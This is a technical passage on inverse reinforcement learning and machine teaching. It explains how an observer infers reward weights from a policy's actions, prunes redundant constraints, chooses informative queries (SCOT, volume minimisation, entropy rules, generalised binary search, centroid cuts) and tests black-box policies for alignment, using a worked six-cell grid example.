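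An observer can also reduce the continuation's influence by planning with a smaller discount factor than the policy's own. Xu and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99. A smaller one gave fewer wrong predictions of the expert's actions at every amount of data they tried. They attribute this to less overfitting, since fewer policies can be optimal when the horizon is short. But it is a risky way to track which weights remain possible. In the six-cell grid, weights of −1 and −2 make the policy take the shortcut at a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who assumed 0.5 and saw the policy take it to the end would conclude that w₁ ≥ 1.375w₀, which rules those weights out.

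### Ties

When w₁ is exactly 0.6 in the two-outcome example, a and b are equally good and the policy may take either, so observing one of them does not rule out 0.6. If the policy mixes tied actions and the observer sees both, the inequality becomes an equation, max(w₁, 1 − w₁) = 0.6. This narrows w₁ to two values, 0.4 and 0.6, but the observer still cannot tell which is correct.

Methods that sample candidate weights handle equations poorly, because a random candidate almost never satisfies one exactly. Brown and Niekum found this problem in an earlier teaching algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which measured the learner's uncertainty as the volume of the set of weights still possible. Once the learner has seen two tied actions in the same state, that volume is zero and the algorithm stops, even if the weights are otherwise unconstrained.

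Ties later in the continuation do not make the inequality false, because all optimal continuations have the same value under the true weights.

### What sampled actions cannot certify

These inferences assume that the policy is optimal for some weights. Without that assumption, an action rules out no weights, because the policy might have taken it by chance. The same problem arises when an observer already has a reward and only wants to check the policy against it. Brown and colleagues use a random policy to prove that no finite number of sampled actions can certify that an arbitrary black-box policy is optimal under that reward.

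Repeated queries soon reveal that a policy is random, but rare mistakes take many more queries to detect. A policy that errs in a certain state once in 1,000 visits on average has a 37% chance of choosing the correct action in all of 1,000 queries there. The observer needs 2,995 queries to bring that chance below 5%. The proof rules out only certainty, so with enough queries the observer can still become confident that mistakes are rare in the states it has tested.

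If the policy is deterministic, one query shows everything it does in that state, so the observer can check a finite set of states one by one. If the policy is stochastic but the observer has access to its action probabilities, Brown and colleagues note that the observer only has to check, in every state, that each action with positive probability is optimal under the observer's own reward. Neither check requires the policy to be rational, meaning optimal for some reward.

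Rationality alone does not remove this problem, even if the observer rules out zero weights. Suppose a policy's weights make the detour and the shortcut in the grid equally good. The policy could go down from the top right 999 times in 1,000 and left the other time, and still be perfectly rational. An observer with weights of −1 and −4 would lose 1.31 in value whenever the policy went left, but might never see it do so in a test. Rationality does link actions to weights, because every action sampled from a rational policy must be one of the best available under its weights.

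Such ties are rare. If the weights come from a continuous distribution, two actions tie with probability zero unless their best continuations have identical feature counts, in which case the choice between them doesn't matter. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows for ties by assuming that the policy takes each action it uses with at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.1, the chance of missing a particular action in 44 samples is below 1%. The observer doesn't have to estimate how often the policy takes each action, because the set of rewards consistent with the policy depends only on which actions it uses.

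Even under these assumptions, an observer cannot infer what the policy will do later from its action at a single state. In the two-outcome example, an observer who is certain that the policy always takes action a still cannot tell w₁ = 0.2 from w₁ = 0.8 until it queries the later choice.

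## Which states repeat what others already show, and how few would suffice?

In the six-cell grid with the shaded cell, the complete policy gives 15 inequalities, but two of them, w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, are enough to define the consistent reward set. The other 13 are redundant constraints, which an observer can drop without changing the set. If the observer knew in advance which states produce those two inequalities, it would need to query only those states.

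### Testing a constraint

Write each constraint as n·w ≥ 0, where n is the difference in feature counts between the chosen action and an alternative. The vector n is the constraint's normal. It stands at right angles to the boundary and points towards the weights that the constraint allows. To test the constraint, the observer sets it aside and solves a linear program:

minimise n·w, subject to nᵢ·w ≥ 0 for every other constraint i and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight j.

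If the minimum is zero, every weight vector that satisfies the other constraints also satisfies this one, so this constraint is redundant. If the minimum is negative, the solution is a weight vector that only this constraint rules out. Limiting the weights keeps the minimum finite and doesn't change whether the constraint is redundant.

In the grid, the action at the bottom middle gives the constraint w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0. Without it, the smallest value of w₀ − w₁ that the other constraints allow is still zero, so it is redundant. The action at the top right gives 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0. Without that constraint, the left side can fall to −1.539, at the weights (−1, −1). An agent with those weights would take the shortcut from the top right, but the observed actions in the other four cells are all optimal for it, so only the top right cell can rule those weights out.

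An equivalent condition is that the constraint's normal is a combination of the other normals with no negative coefficients. For the constraint from the bottom middle,

w₀ − w₁ = (2.539w₀ − w₁) + 1.539(−w₀).

Both terms on the right are at least zero for any weights in the set, so the left side is too. Conversely, every redundant constraint can be written as such a combination, by Farkas' lemma.

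The observer has to remove redundant constraints one at a time. Twelve of the 15 inequalities reduce to w₀ ≤ 0, and each is redundant as long as another copy remains. Testing all the inequalities against the full list and then deleting every redundant one would remove w₀ ≤ 0 altogether. Brown and Niekum therefore go through the list once and delete each redundant constraint as soon as they find it. Before that, they scale every normal to the same length and discard duplicates and zero normals.

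A linear program cannot directly handle strict inequalities, such as those of the aligned reward polytope, so they need a small change. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) require the left side of every other constraint to be at least 1, then minimise n·w, the left side of the constraint being tested, with no limits on the weights. If some weights satisfy all the constraints, the minimum is positive for a redundant constraint and minus infinity for a necessary one. The minimum for w₀ − w₁ is 2.539, so that constraint is redundant.

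### Redundant queries

A query is redundant if all the remaining weights already predict the same action, leaving aside zero weights and ties. A query can produce redundant constraints and still be useful. For example, the action at the top right gives two redundant copies of w₀ ≤ 0, but it also gives the one inequality that no other cell supplies. A state can also be worth querying at first and later turn out to have been unnecessary.

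Suppose the observer starts knowing only that both weights lie between −1 and 1, and queries the top right cell last. The table shows how much of that square of possible weights remains after each answer, allowing for every possible continuation.

| Cell queried | Answer | Weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | up | 25% |
| Shaded | left | 23.8% |
| Bottom middle | left | 12.5% |
| Bottom right | left | 12.5% |
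| Top right | down | 4.9% |

Only the query at the bottom right was redundant when the observer made it. The other four answers each ruled something out, but the answers at the bottom left and top right alone would have been enough. If the observer had started with those two cells, the other three queries would have been redundant.

Only a query at the top right cell can distinguish weights of (−1, −2) from weights of (−1, −4), so any sufficient set must include that cell. If the observer knows the continuation, querying it is enough. Otherwise, weights such as (1, 0) remain possible, and a second query at the bottom left rules them out.

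### The smallest sufficient set

Someone who already knows the policy and its feature counts can look for the fewest states whose constraints include all the necessary ones. This is a set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets from a given collection that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the necessary constraints, and each state corresponds to the set of constraints that its action provides.

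Bharti and colleagues give an example with a very large saving. A board has six slots, and each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, which differ in their number of edges. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. The learner copies actions directly, so no continuation is involved. It scores each slot as w₁ times the slot's number plus w₂ times the diamond's number of edges, and picks the slot with the highest score.

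Two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach the rule. A board with a tie shows that w₁ > 0. The hardest choice between unequal diamonds is between the best one in slot 1 and one with a single edge fewer in slot 6. Choosing slot 1 there shows that w₂ > 5w₁. The constraints from every other board follow from these two inequalities. No single board can give both, because a diamond in slot 1 never wins a tie.

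With two weights, a wedge of possible rewards has only two edges, so at most two constraints are necessary. There is no such limit with three weights, as another of Bharti and colleagues' examples shows. The states are numbered 2 to n, and the normals from state s are spread evenly around a circle, like the corners of a regular polygon with s sides. The corners for state 5 are also corners for state 10, so a teacher who shows state 10 can skip state 5. In general, the teacher can skip any state whose number divides another state's number. (Their proposition has the division the wrong way round, though their proof has it right.) If n is 44, the teacher must show states 23 to 44, which are 22 of the 43 states, to teach only three weights.

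Finding the necessary constraints is relatively easy, since it takes one linear program per constraint. But Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of states that covers those constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), finds a small set approximately. It belongs to machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who knows the right answer can convey it with few examples. The teacher knows the reward weights and chooses which of its own actions to show to a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning. SCOT works as follows:

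1. Compute an optimal policy for the known weights.
2. Calculate the feature counts for every state and action, with that policy as the continuation.
3. List the half-space constraints and scale their normals to length 1.
4. Remove the redundant constraints by linear programming.
5. Follow the policy from each possible starting state for a fixed number of steps, and note which of the necessary constraints each trajectory provides.
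6. Choose the trajectory that covers the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

A trajectory may consist of a single state-action pair. If the policy is random, the teacher generates several trajectories from each starting state. Brown and Niekum prove that the algorithm always stops, provided the candidate trajectories reach every state that provides a necessary constraint.

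In the six-cell grid, the 15 inequalities have four distinct normals, and the linear programs remove two as redundant. The top right cell provides both of the remaining constraints, while each of the other cells provides only w₀ ≤ 0. SCOT therefore chooses the top right cell and stops after one pair, since it assumes that the learner can calculate the teacher's feature counts.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to several environments and to other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons between trajectories. One of its measures of success is coverage, the share of all distinct constraints that the chosen examples provide. The method removes duplicate constraints, but the paper does not mention removing redundant ones, so low coverage need not mean that the reward is still uncertain. In the six-cell grid,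 showing "down" at the top right would score only 50% because it provides two of the four distinct constraints, even though the other two add nothing.

### Volume minimisation

The main alternative measures how much uncertainty each demonstration removes. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) samples weight vectors at random from a box and counts how many satisfy all the constraints so far. It then adds the demonstration that lowers this count the most, and repeats.

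On Cakmak and Lopes's maps, their method started demonstrations where two routes were almost equally good. One map had two kinds of terrain, and the method chose a starting point where avoiding the terrain with the higher penalty only just made up for taking the longer route. A demonstration from there tightly limits the possible ratio of the two penalties. Learners given randomly chosen demonstrations needed about 16 times as many to do as well as learners given the method's demonstrations on two of the tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two. People choosing demonstrations picked more informative ones when Cakmak and Lopes explained the principle to them.

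Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight kinds of cell and a discount factor of 0.95. Each example was one state-action pair. A learner inferred the reward weights from the examples and used those weights to plan. Brown and Niekum then counted the cells where the learner's action was not optimal under the true reward.

| Method | Pairs shown | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
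|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.85 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.62% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.67% | 0.97 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 10.1% | 0 |

SCOT's error rate is about half a cell per grid. Keeping the redundant constraints nearly quadrupled the number of examples but barely changed the errors. Volume minimisation was far less accurate, even with 10 million samples and almost three hours of computing per grid.

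The volume method stops too early. Brown and Niekum ended it when no further example reduced the estimated volume, but that estimate can reach zero while much is still unknown. This happens when ties confine the weights to a set with no volume, or when there are so many weights that random samples miss the remaining region. For example, if a learner knows only the signs of eight weights and their order by absolute size, the weights that fit fill about one part in 10.3 million of the box, so 10 million random samples will contain about one of them. In a separate test with no ties, on 6×6 grids with a million samples, volume minimisation chose too few demonstrations once there were ten or more features.

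The experiment doesn't show whether volume is a poor guide to choosing the next example, because the volume method used about half as many pairs as SCOT and Brown and Niekum did not compare the two at equal numbers. SCOT and random selection used almost the same number of pairs, so comparing them is fairer. Choosing pairs with SCOT rather than at random cut the share of wrong actions by a factor of 15. The average loss in value was small for both, at 0.001 for SCOT and 0.015 for random selection, compared with 0.555 for the best volume method.

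### What the greedy choice guarantees

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations, but greedy set cover does not have that guarantee. Such a guarantee would normally mean that SCOT never uses more than 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times as many demonstrations as necessary.

Suppose there are 30 necessary constraints, and two states are enough to cover them, with 15 each and no overlap. Four other states cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 constraints, also without overlapping one another, and each takes half of its constraints from each group of 15. A greedy algorithm first picks the state that covers 16, which leaves seven constraints in each group. It then picks the state that covers 8, since either of the original two would add only seven, and continues this way until it has chosen all four. The hardness proof by Bharti and colleagues shows how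 to build any such pattern with only three weights. The construction also works for a decision process if each action leads straight to its own end state.

Larger versions of this example make the ratio as large as one likes. Mount (2025), in lecture notes on the problem, gives one in which the greedy algorithm uses about (log₂ n)/2 times the smallest number of sets, where n is the number of items. The correct upper limit is also logarithmic. As algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm* sets out, the greedy algorithm uses at most

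H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

times the smallest number, where d is the size of the largest set. H(d) is roughly 0.58 + ln d. Chvátal (1979), in *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem*, proved a logarithmic limit for the more general problem in which sets have different costs. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly.

For single state-action pairs in a grid, the correct limit is still fairly tight. With four actions, each pair gives at most three constraints, so SCOT uses at most H(3) = 1.83 times the smallest possible number of pairs. It averaged 17.16 pairs, so no method could have covered the same constraints with fewer than about 9.4 on average. A trajectory of 20 steps may cover up to 60 constraints, which raises the limit to 4.68. Bharti and colleagues give the limit as log(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions, but this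 is slightly too low, since it would be zero with two actions.

The figure 1 − 1/e belongs to a different problem, that of covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets. For that problem, the greedy selection covers at least 63% as many items as the best selection. In the example with 30 constraints, the first two greedy choices cover 24, while the best two cover all 30.

Cakmak and Lopes prove a guarantee of this kind for volume. If the best set of a given size would rule out 95% of the possible weights, the greedy set of the same size rules out at least 60%, provided the volumes are exact. Their theorem has a sign error. They measure success as the negative of the fraction of weights that remain, and under that measure their inequality would imply that the greedy set does better than the best one. The result holds when success is measured as the fraction ruled out.

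### Testing a policy against a known reward

Brown and colleagues compare three ways to choose the states at which to check a black-box policy against the observer's own reward. In all three, the policy passes if every action it gives is optimal under that reward. An aligned policy therefore always passes, but a misaligned one may pass too, which is a false positive.

The simplest test looks for critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference to value. It queries every state where

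Q*(s, π*(s)) − average of Q*(s, a) over all actions a > t,

and t is a threshold that the observer sets. A large difference in value makes a mistake costly, but does not make the answer informative. Suppose the observer's weights in the six-cell grid are −1 for white and −4 for shaded, which it scales to a vector of length 1. The left side of the inequality is then 0.48 at the shaded cell, 0.29 at the bottom middle, 0.19 at the bottom left, 0.16 at the bottom right and 0.15 at the top right. The most informative cell comes last. With a threshold of 0.2, which Brown and colleagues used in their experiments, the test queries only the shaded cell and the bottom middle. A policy with weights of −1 and −2 passes, although it takes the shortcut from the top right, where the observer prefers the detour.

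The second test, ARP-bb, uses the aligned reward polytope (the "bb" stands for black box). It removes the polytope's redundant constraints and queries the states that the remaining ones came from. In the six-cell grid, one of these states is always the top right. The other constraint, w₀ < 0, arises in all five cells, so the result depends on which copy is kept. If that copy also comes from the top right, the test queries only that state. An agent with weights (1, 0) can answer "down" there and then stay on white cells forever, since a single action does not reveal what the agent does next. The test is certain to detect that agent only if the kept copy comes from the bottom left or the shaded cell.

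The third test runs SCOT, hides the actions in the trajectories it selects, and queries the policy for its action in each state along them. In the six-cell grid, SCOT selects the trajectory that starts at the top right and goes through the bottom row to the goal. Of the four resulting queries, those at the bottom right and bottom middle are unnecessary, but the one at the bottom left catches the agent that never finishes. Testing a whole trajectory takes more queries, but it also checks much of the continuation.

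Brown and colleagues compared the critical-state test, SCOT and ARP-bb on random grids. For each combination of grid size and number of features, they generated 50 grids, each with a random true reward, and tried the tests on policies that were optimal for 50 other random rewards. The critical-state test got longer as the grid grew, even when the number of features stayed the same, because large grids contain many states that matter for the same reason. Lowering its threshold made the test more accurate but longer, and raising it let more misaligned policies pass. ARP-bb's tests were much shorter, and their length grew with the number of features. SCOT's tests were between the two in length.

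SCOT was the most accurate of the three, with only occasional false positives. ARP-bb was also accurate but passed more misaligned policies. Accuracy in these experiments is 1 minus the false positive rate, so ARP-bb cannot rank above SCOT, although one sentence in the paper can be read that way. ARP-bb may still be the better choice for an observer who can make only a few queries. SCOT's extra queries are worth making if passing a bad policy would do serious harm.

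### Why the weights have to be known

All of these methods begin by computing an optimal policy from known weights. The critical-state test also needs the weights to calculate how much each choice matters. SCOT uses them only in its first step, because the constraints depend only on the policy and its feature counts. An observer with the complete policy could therefore run the rest of SCOT without knowing the reward, but would have no states left to query. The result is still useful as a benchmark for methods that had to choose their queries without the complete policy.

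An observer can also run the linear-programming test without knowing the weights, using the constraints from answers it already has, as long as it knows the continuations. But it cannot use the test to predict which constraint an unqueried state would add, because that depends on the policy's answer there and on what the policy does next.

Replacing the true weights with a guess can make SCOT choose the wrong states. Suppose the true weights in the six-cell grid are −1 and −4, but the observer guesses −1 and −2. Under the guess, the policy takes the shortcut from the top right, and the necessary constraints are w₁ ≥ 2.539w₀ and w₁ ≤ w₀. SCOT covers these constraints by choosing the top right and either the bottom middle or the bottom right. The real policy answers "down" at the top right and "left" at either of the others. The observer can tell from these answers that its guess was wrong,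 but they still allow weights of (1, 0), which a query at the bottom left would have ruled out.

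## How can an observer who does not know the weights choose the next state?

An observer can keep many candidate weight vectors, rather than plan its queries around one guess, and look for a state where the candidates lead to different actions. Whatever the policy does there, some of the candidates must be wrong.

### The query loop

The observer works as follows:

1. Draw a large sample of weight vectors from the remaining weights.
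2. Compute the optimal actions in every state for each sampled vector.
3. In each state, count the samples under which each action is optimal.
4. Query the state where the samples divide most evenly between actions.
5. Discard every sample under which the policy's answer is not optimal.
6. Stop if every state has an action that is optimal under all the samples left. Otherwise go back to step 3, drawing new samples if few remain.

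Step 2 plans for each sample separately, so the observer doesn't have to guess the continuation. When the loop stops, the observer may still know little about the weights, but it has a policy that is optimal under every remaining sample.

Agreement among the samples doesn't prove that all the remaining weights agree. If 500 samples are left, there is a 5% chance that they miss a group of weights making up 0.6% of the remaining set. Drawing new samples also becomes harder as the set shrinks. Brown and Niekum mention hit-and-run sampling, a random walk inside the set, as one option, but it needs long runs and fails if ties have left the set with no interior.

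### The order of queries in the six-cell grid

In the grid with the shaded cell, only the direction of (w₀, w₁) affects behaviour, so the observer can spread its samples evenly over 360°. The table lists the optimal actions in each cell, with angles measured from the direction (1, 0) towards (0, 1).

| Direction | Width | Top right | Shaded | Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
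| −90° to 45° | 135° | all but left | right, down | all but up | all but up | all |
| 45° to 180° | 135° | left | up | right | up | up, left |
| 180° to 185.7° | 5.7° | left | up | up | up | up, left |
| 185.7° to 225° | 39.3° | left | left | up | up | up, left |
| 225° to 248.5° | 23.5° | left | left | up | left | left |
| 248.5° to 270° | 21.5° | down | left | up | left | left |

Suppose the observer starts at the top right and the policy moves down. That action is optimal for the directions in the first and last rows, which cover 156.5°. If the policy then moves up at the bottom left, only the last row's directions remain, covering 21.5°. These are exactly the directions consistent with the full policy, so querying the other three cells would not narrow the set further.

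The 135° in the first row are consistent with the answer "down" only because of ties. When w₀ is positive and larger than w₁, the agent does best by staying on white cells forever, and from the top right it can do so by moving up, right or down. If the planner returned only one optimal action per sample, it might choose "up" for some of these weights, and the observer would then wrongly discard them. Arbitrary choices between tied actions could also make samples appear to disagree when they do not, which could keep the loop from ever stopping. The observer should therefore record every optimal action.

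The loop would start at the shaded cell rather than the top right, because the samples divide most evenly there. One measure of evenness is the size of the largest group of samples that share an optimal action. That group covers 140.7° at the shaded cell, 180° at the bottom middle, 203.5° at the top right and 270° at the bottom left. At the bottom right it covers all 360°, because moving left there is optimal whatever the weights are. The answer "left" at the shaded cell leaves 84.3°. Querying the bottom middle next leaves 45°, and then querying the top right leaves 21.5°.

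The observer made three queries when two would have been enough, but could not have known this in advance. If every direction is equally likely and the policy chooses evenly between tied actions, the loop needs 1.75 queries on average, while any strategy that starts at the top right needs at least 2.07.

### The entropy rule

Lopes and colleagues measure disagreement with entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Like Cohn and colleagues, they take the probability of action a in state s to be proportional to exp(ηQ*(s, a)). Each candidate reward then gives a definite probability π(s, a) to each action. The candidates differ, so the observer has a distribution over the possible values of π(s, a). Lopes and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals and write μ(k) for the probability that π(s, a) lies in interval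 k. The observer queries the state with the highest value of

H(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ μ(k) log μ(k),

where |A| is the number of actions and the sum runs over all actions and intervals.

In one example from Lopes and colleagues, the policy moves left or right along 21 points between −1 and 1 to find the highest point of a curve. The observer begins with the policy's actions at the three points nearest each end. The 15 points in between leave 16 possible places for the policy to switch from moving right to moving left. The rule queries 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the four answers locate the switch between 0.1 and 0.2. Four is the minimum for 16 possibilities, since each answer has two possible values. Lopes and colleagues note that their rule roughly carries out the bisection method.

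On a 15×15 grid where the only unknown was the position of the goal, the rule needed about a third as many samples as random selection to reach the same error. On a 10×10 grid where every cell had its own independent reward, it gave no apparent advantage. Such rewards can make any policy optimal, so the action in one state gives no information about the action in another, and no way of choosing states can help much.

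Planning again takes the most computation. With 100 states, the observer had to solve about 12,000 decision problems to estimate the distribution over rewards. Lopes and colleagues reduced this to about 70 by finding the most likely reward and sampling only near it. This shortcut can fail if very different rewards fit the answers equally well.

The rule also has a less obvious weakness, which is that it measures uncertainty about action probabilities rather than about which action is best. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the observer may already know the best action in a state but not how often the policy takes it. The rule may prefer that state to one where the best action is unknown. (Their text says that the rule prefers the other state, but the formula gives the opposite.)

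Suppose that, in the six-cell grid, every direction is equally likely, η is so large that the policy only chooses between tied actions, and the intervals are narrow enough to separate the resulting probabilities. H is then 1.18 bits at the bottom right, between 1.03 and 1.08 at the three other white cells, and 0.91 at the shaded cell. The rule picks the bottom right, where "left" is optimal under all weights, so observing it rules nothing out. An observer that updates probabilities still learns something from this answer, because "left" is one of four tied actions under some weights and the only optimal action under others. The probability of the consistent reward set rises from 6% to 13%. But this inference is sound only if the policy chooses evenly between tied actions.

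A simpler rule uses the entropy of the predicted action itself, but it can fail when actions are equally good. Bajgar and colleagues examine a version that adds up this entropy along a trajectory. Their grid has a jail cell that the agent can never leave, so every action there is equally good. The predicted action stays as uncertain as possible however often the observer queries that cell, so the rule can keep selecting it forever. The rule of Lopes and colleagues avoids this problem because the observer can be certain that four actions each have a probability of one quarter.

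Brown and Niekum tested the entropy rule on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features, where each query returned a whole trajectory. It did about as well as two other active rules at first but ended up no better than random selection. They say this matches the earlier result of Lopes and colleagues, but that result came from grids with 100 independent rewards. In Brown and Niekum's grids, the 100 cells share ten weights, so a learner can generalise from some cells to others. A better explanation may be that the rule is based on action probabilities.

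### Generalised binary search

Binary search finds a number in an ordered list by repeatedly checking the middle. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies a version that doesn't need an ordering. The observer has N hypotheses, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every possible query, and makes the query that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. No method can guarantee finding the correct hypothesis in fewer than log₂ N queries, because each answer has only two possible values.

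Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this method to policies with several actions. Their hypotheses are a finite sample of reward functions. For each hypothesis h, they set h(s, a) to +1 if action a is optimal in state s and to −1 if it is not. In the basic version, every hypothesis has exactly one optimal action per state. The policy takes that action with probability g and each of the others with probability e, so

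g + (|A| − 1)e = 1.

After each answer, the observer multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by g if the answer is optimal under it and by e if not, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With four actions, g = 0.7 and e = 0.1, the odds of a hypothesis that fits the answer against one that doesn't increase sevenfold. No probability falls to zero, so a mistaken answer does not eliminate the true hypothesis.

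The observer then computes

W(s) = max over a of Σ p(h) h(s, a)

for each state, where p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, and queries the state with the lowest W. If the most widely supported action in a state has total probability m, then W = 2m − 1, so this is the state where the leading action has the least support. There is one exception. If two states have different leading actions but only one hypothesis treats the two states differently, and both have a W above the minimum, the observer picks one of them at random.

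This rule considers only the share of hypotheses that support the leading action, which limits the worst case but may be less efficient on average. Suppose there are ten actions. In state X, half of the hypotheses support one action and the rest divide evenly among the other nine. In state Y, three actions have shares of 45%, 45% and 10%. The rule selects Y, where an error-free answer leaves at most 45% of the hypotheses. Such an answer at X could leave 50%, but would leave 28% on average, compared with 42% at Y.

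#### The bound and its conditions

Melo and Lopes prove that after t queries the most probable hypothesis is wrong with probability at most N(1 − λ)^t. The observer can therefore limit this probability to δ with

t ≥ (1/λ) log(N/δ)

queries, where log is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by ten adds only 2.3/λ queries. The rate is

λ = ε × min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4}, with ε = (ĝ − ê)(g/ĝ − e/ê),

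where ĝ and ê are the observer's estimates of g and e. If these probabilities vary between states, ε takes its lowest value over the states.

The observer has to overestimate how often the policy makes mistakes. If its estimates are exactly right, g/ĝ and e/ê are both 1, so ε and λ are zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Even in the best case, where the policy makes no mistakes and the observer's estimate of e is close to zero, λ is at most 1/4. With 500 hypotheses, the bound then requires 37 queries for 95% confidence, whereas ten queries would reveal the entire policy in an environment with ten states.

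The coherence parameter c* measures how well a mixture of states can vary the answers. If some hypothesis makes the same action optimal in every state, c* equals 1 and λ is zero. Melo and Lopes warn that ties make this much more likely. This happens in the six-cell grid, where "down" is optimal in all five cells for every direction in the table's first row.

The remaining condition is that the states form a connected network. Nowak calls two queries k-neighbours if at most k hypotheses give them different answers, and calls the problem k-neighborly if a chain of k-neighbours connects any two queries. Such a chain usually includes a query that splits the hypotheses well, because at most k of them change their answer at each step. The bound of Melo and Lopes requires k = 1, but the grid needs k = 4 with one hypothesis for each row of the table. Even the closest two cells, the shaded cell and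 the bottom middle, differ in two rows. In a decision process, the condition also depends on how the observer names the actions. Giving "up" and "left" different labels in each cell would change k without changing what any answer reveals.

Melo and Lopes acknowledge that the network condition fails when the rewards are rich enough to make every policy optimal. For problems with ties, they offer a weaker version that looks for at least one optimal action in each state and stops once W is above a threshold everywhere. This version replaces the basic error model with a single probability that the answer is one of the optimal actions.

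These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still be fast when they fail. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives examples where k grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of hypotheses, which makes Nowak's bound very loose.

#### The experiments

Melo and Lopes gave the observer 500 candidate rewards, always including the true one. The policy's answers were optimal with probability 0.9. They compared their method with two others: choosing the state where the hypotheses' votes for actions have the highest entropy, and the expected-gain method of Cohn and colleagues. They averaged the results over 200 trials in each environment.

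On random problems with ten states, all three methods learned at a similar rate early on, and generalised binary search finished slightly ahead. The expected-gain method took many times longer to compute, so Melo and Lopes dropped it from the larger tests. With 50 or 100 states, vote entropy did worse as the number of actions rose. They think this is because vote entropy counts disagreement over all the actions, while their own rule concentrates on finding one good action.

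Structured problems took few queries for their size. A driving task with 16,875 states needed about ten, and a maze with 900 states needed about 20. To guarantee distinguishing 500 candidate rewards, any method would need at least four queries in the driving task, which has five actions, and at least five queries in the maze, which has four actions. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze was harder because its reward was zero everywhere except at the goal. Many of the candidates were similar and may have led to the same actions over much of the maze.

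These results don't test the bound, because Melo and Lopes gave the observer the exact error rates, which makes λ zero, and used environments that contained ties. The tests of action queries had no random baseline, so they don't show how much the observer gained by choosing its queries. The candidates also included the true reward, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

### Cuts through the centroid

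An observer can measure progress by counting the remaining hypotheses when the list is finite, but reward weights usually vary continuously, so the natural measure is the volume of the set of weights that are still possible. If that set is convex and each answer cuts it with a hyperplane, the observer can guarantee steady progress by cutting through the centroid, the average of all the points in the set.

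Grünbaum's theorem guarantees that a hyperplane through the centroid of a convex body in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume on each side. This fraction is 4/9 in two dimensions and falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as d grows. *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (2016) states the theorem in a form that holds in every dimension, with between 37% and 63% of the volume on each side.

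The worst case is a cone cut through its centroid, parallel to its base. The centroid lies d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base, so the part nearer the tip is a copy of the cone scaled by that factor in each of d dimensions. For a triangle, that part has (2/3)² = 4/9 of the area. The cone is the worst case because Brunn's theorem limits how sharply the slices of a convex body can taper, and a cone reaches that limit.

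After n such cuts, at most (1 − 1/e)^n of the original volume remains, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the reduction the observer wants. Suppose one weight is fixed to set the scale and eight others each lie between −1 and 1. Reducing the remaining set to the volume of a box one hundredth as wide in every dimension means dividing the volume by 10¹⁶, which takes at most 81 centroid cuts. It would take 54 cuts if each one halved the volume exactly. Halving the width of the target box adds about 12 centroid cuts. Some weights may still be uncertain when the volume is small, because the remaining set may be long and thin.

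The centroid is the average of the remaining weights. The boundary of a half-space constraint passes through the centroid when the two actions are equally good under those average weights. The observer should therefore look for a state where an agent with the average weights would be indifferent between its best actions.

*From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (2015), which applies this method to active learning, notes that the exact centroid is hard to compute. An approximation is enough, though the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set does not give the same guarantee. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) presents Bertsimas and Vempala's result that, if the set is rescaled so that its points have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a cut within 1/(2e), or about 0.18, of the centroid leaves at least 18% of the volume on each side.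 With eight unknown weights, the average of about 240 random samples from the set is typically that close.

### When no good cut is available

The centroid guarantee assumes that the observer can make the cut it wants, but the only cuts available are those produced by the environment's states and actions. Suppose both weights in the six-cell grid start between −1 and 1, and the policy moves up at the bottom left. The remaining weights form a square with its centroid at (−0.5, −0.5). The boundary at the bottom middle, w₁ = w₀, passes through this point, and the answer "left" halves the area. The centroid is now at (−0.33, −0.67), where w₁ = 2w₀, but the only boundary that still crosses the set is w₁ = 2.539w₀, at the top right. The answer "down" there leaves 39% of the remaining area. No boundary crosses the set after that, so further queries cannot narrow it.

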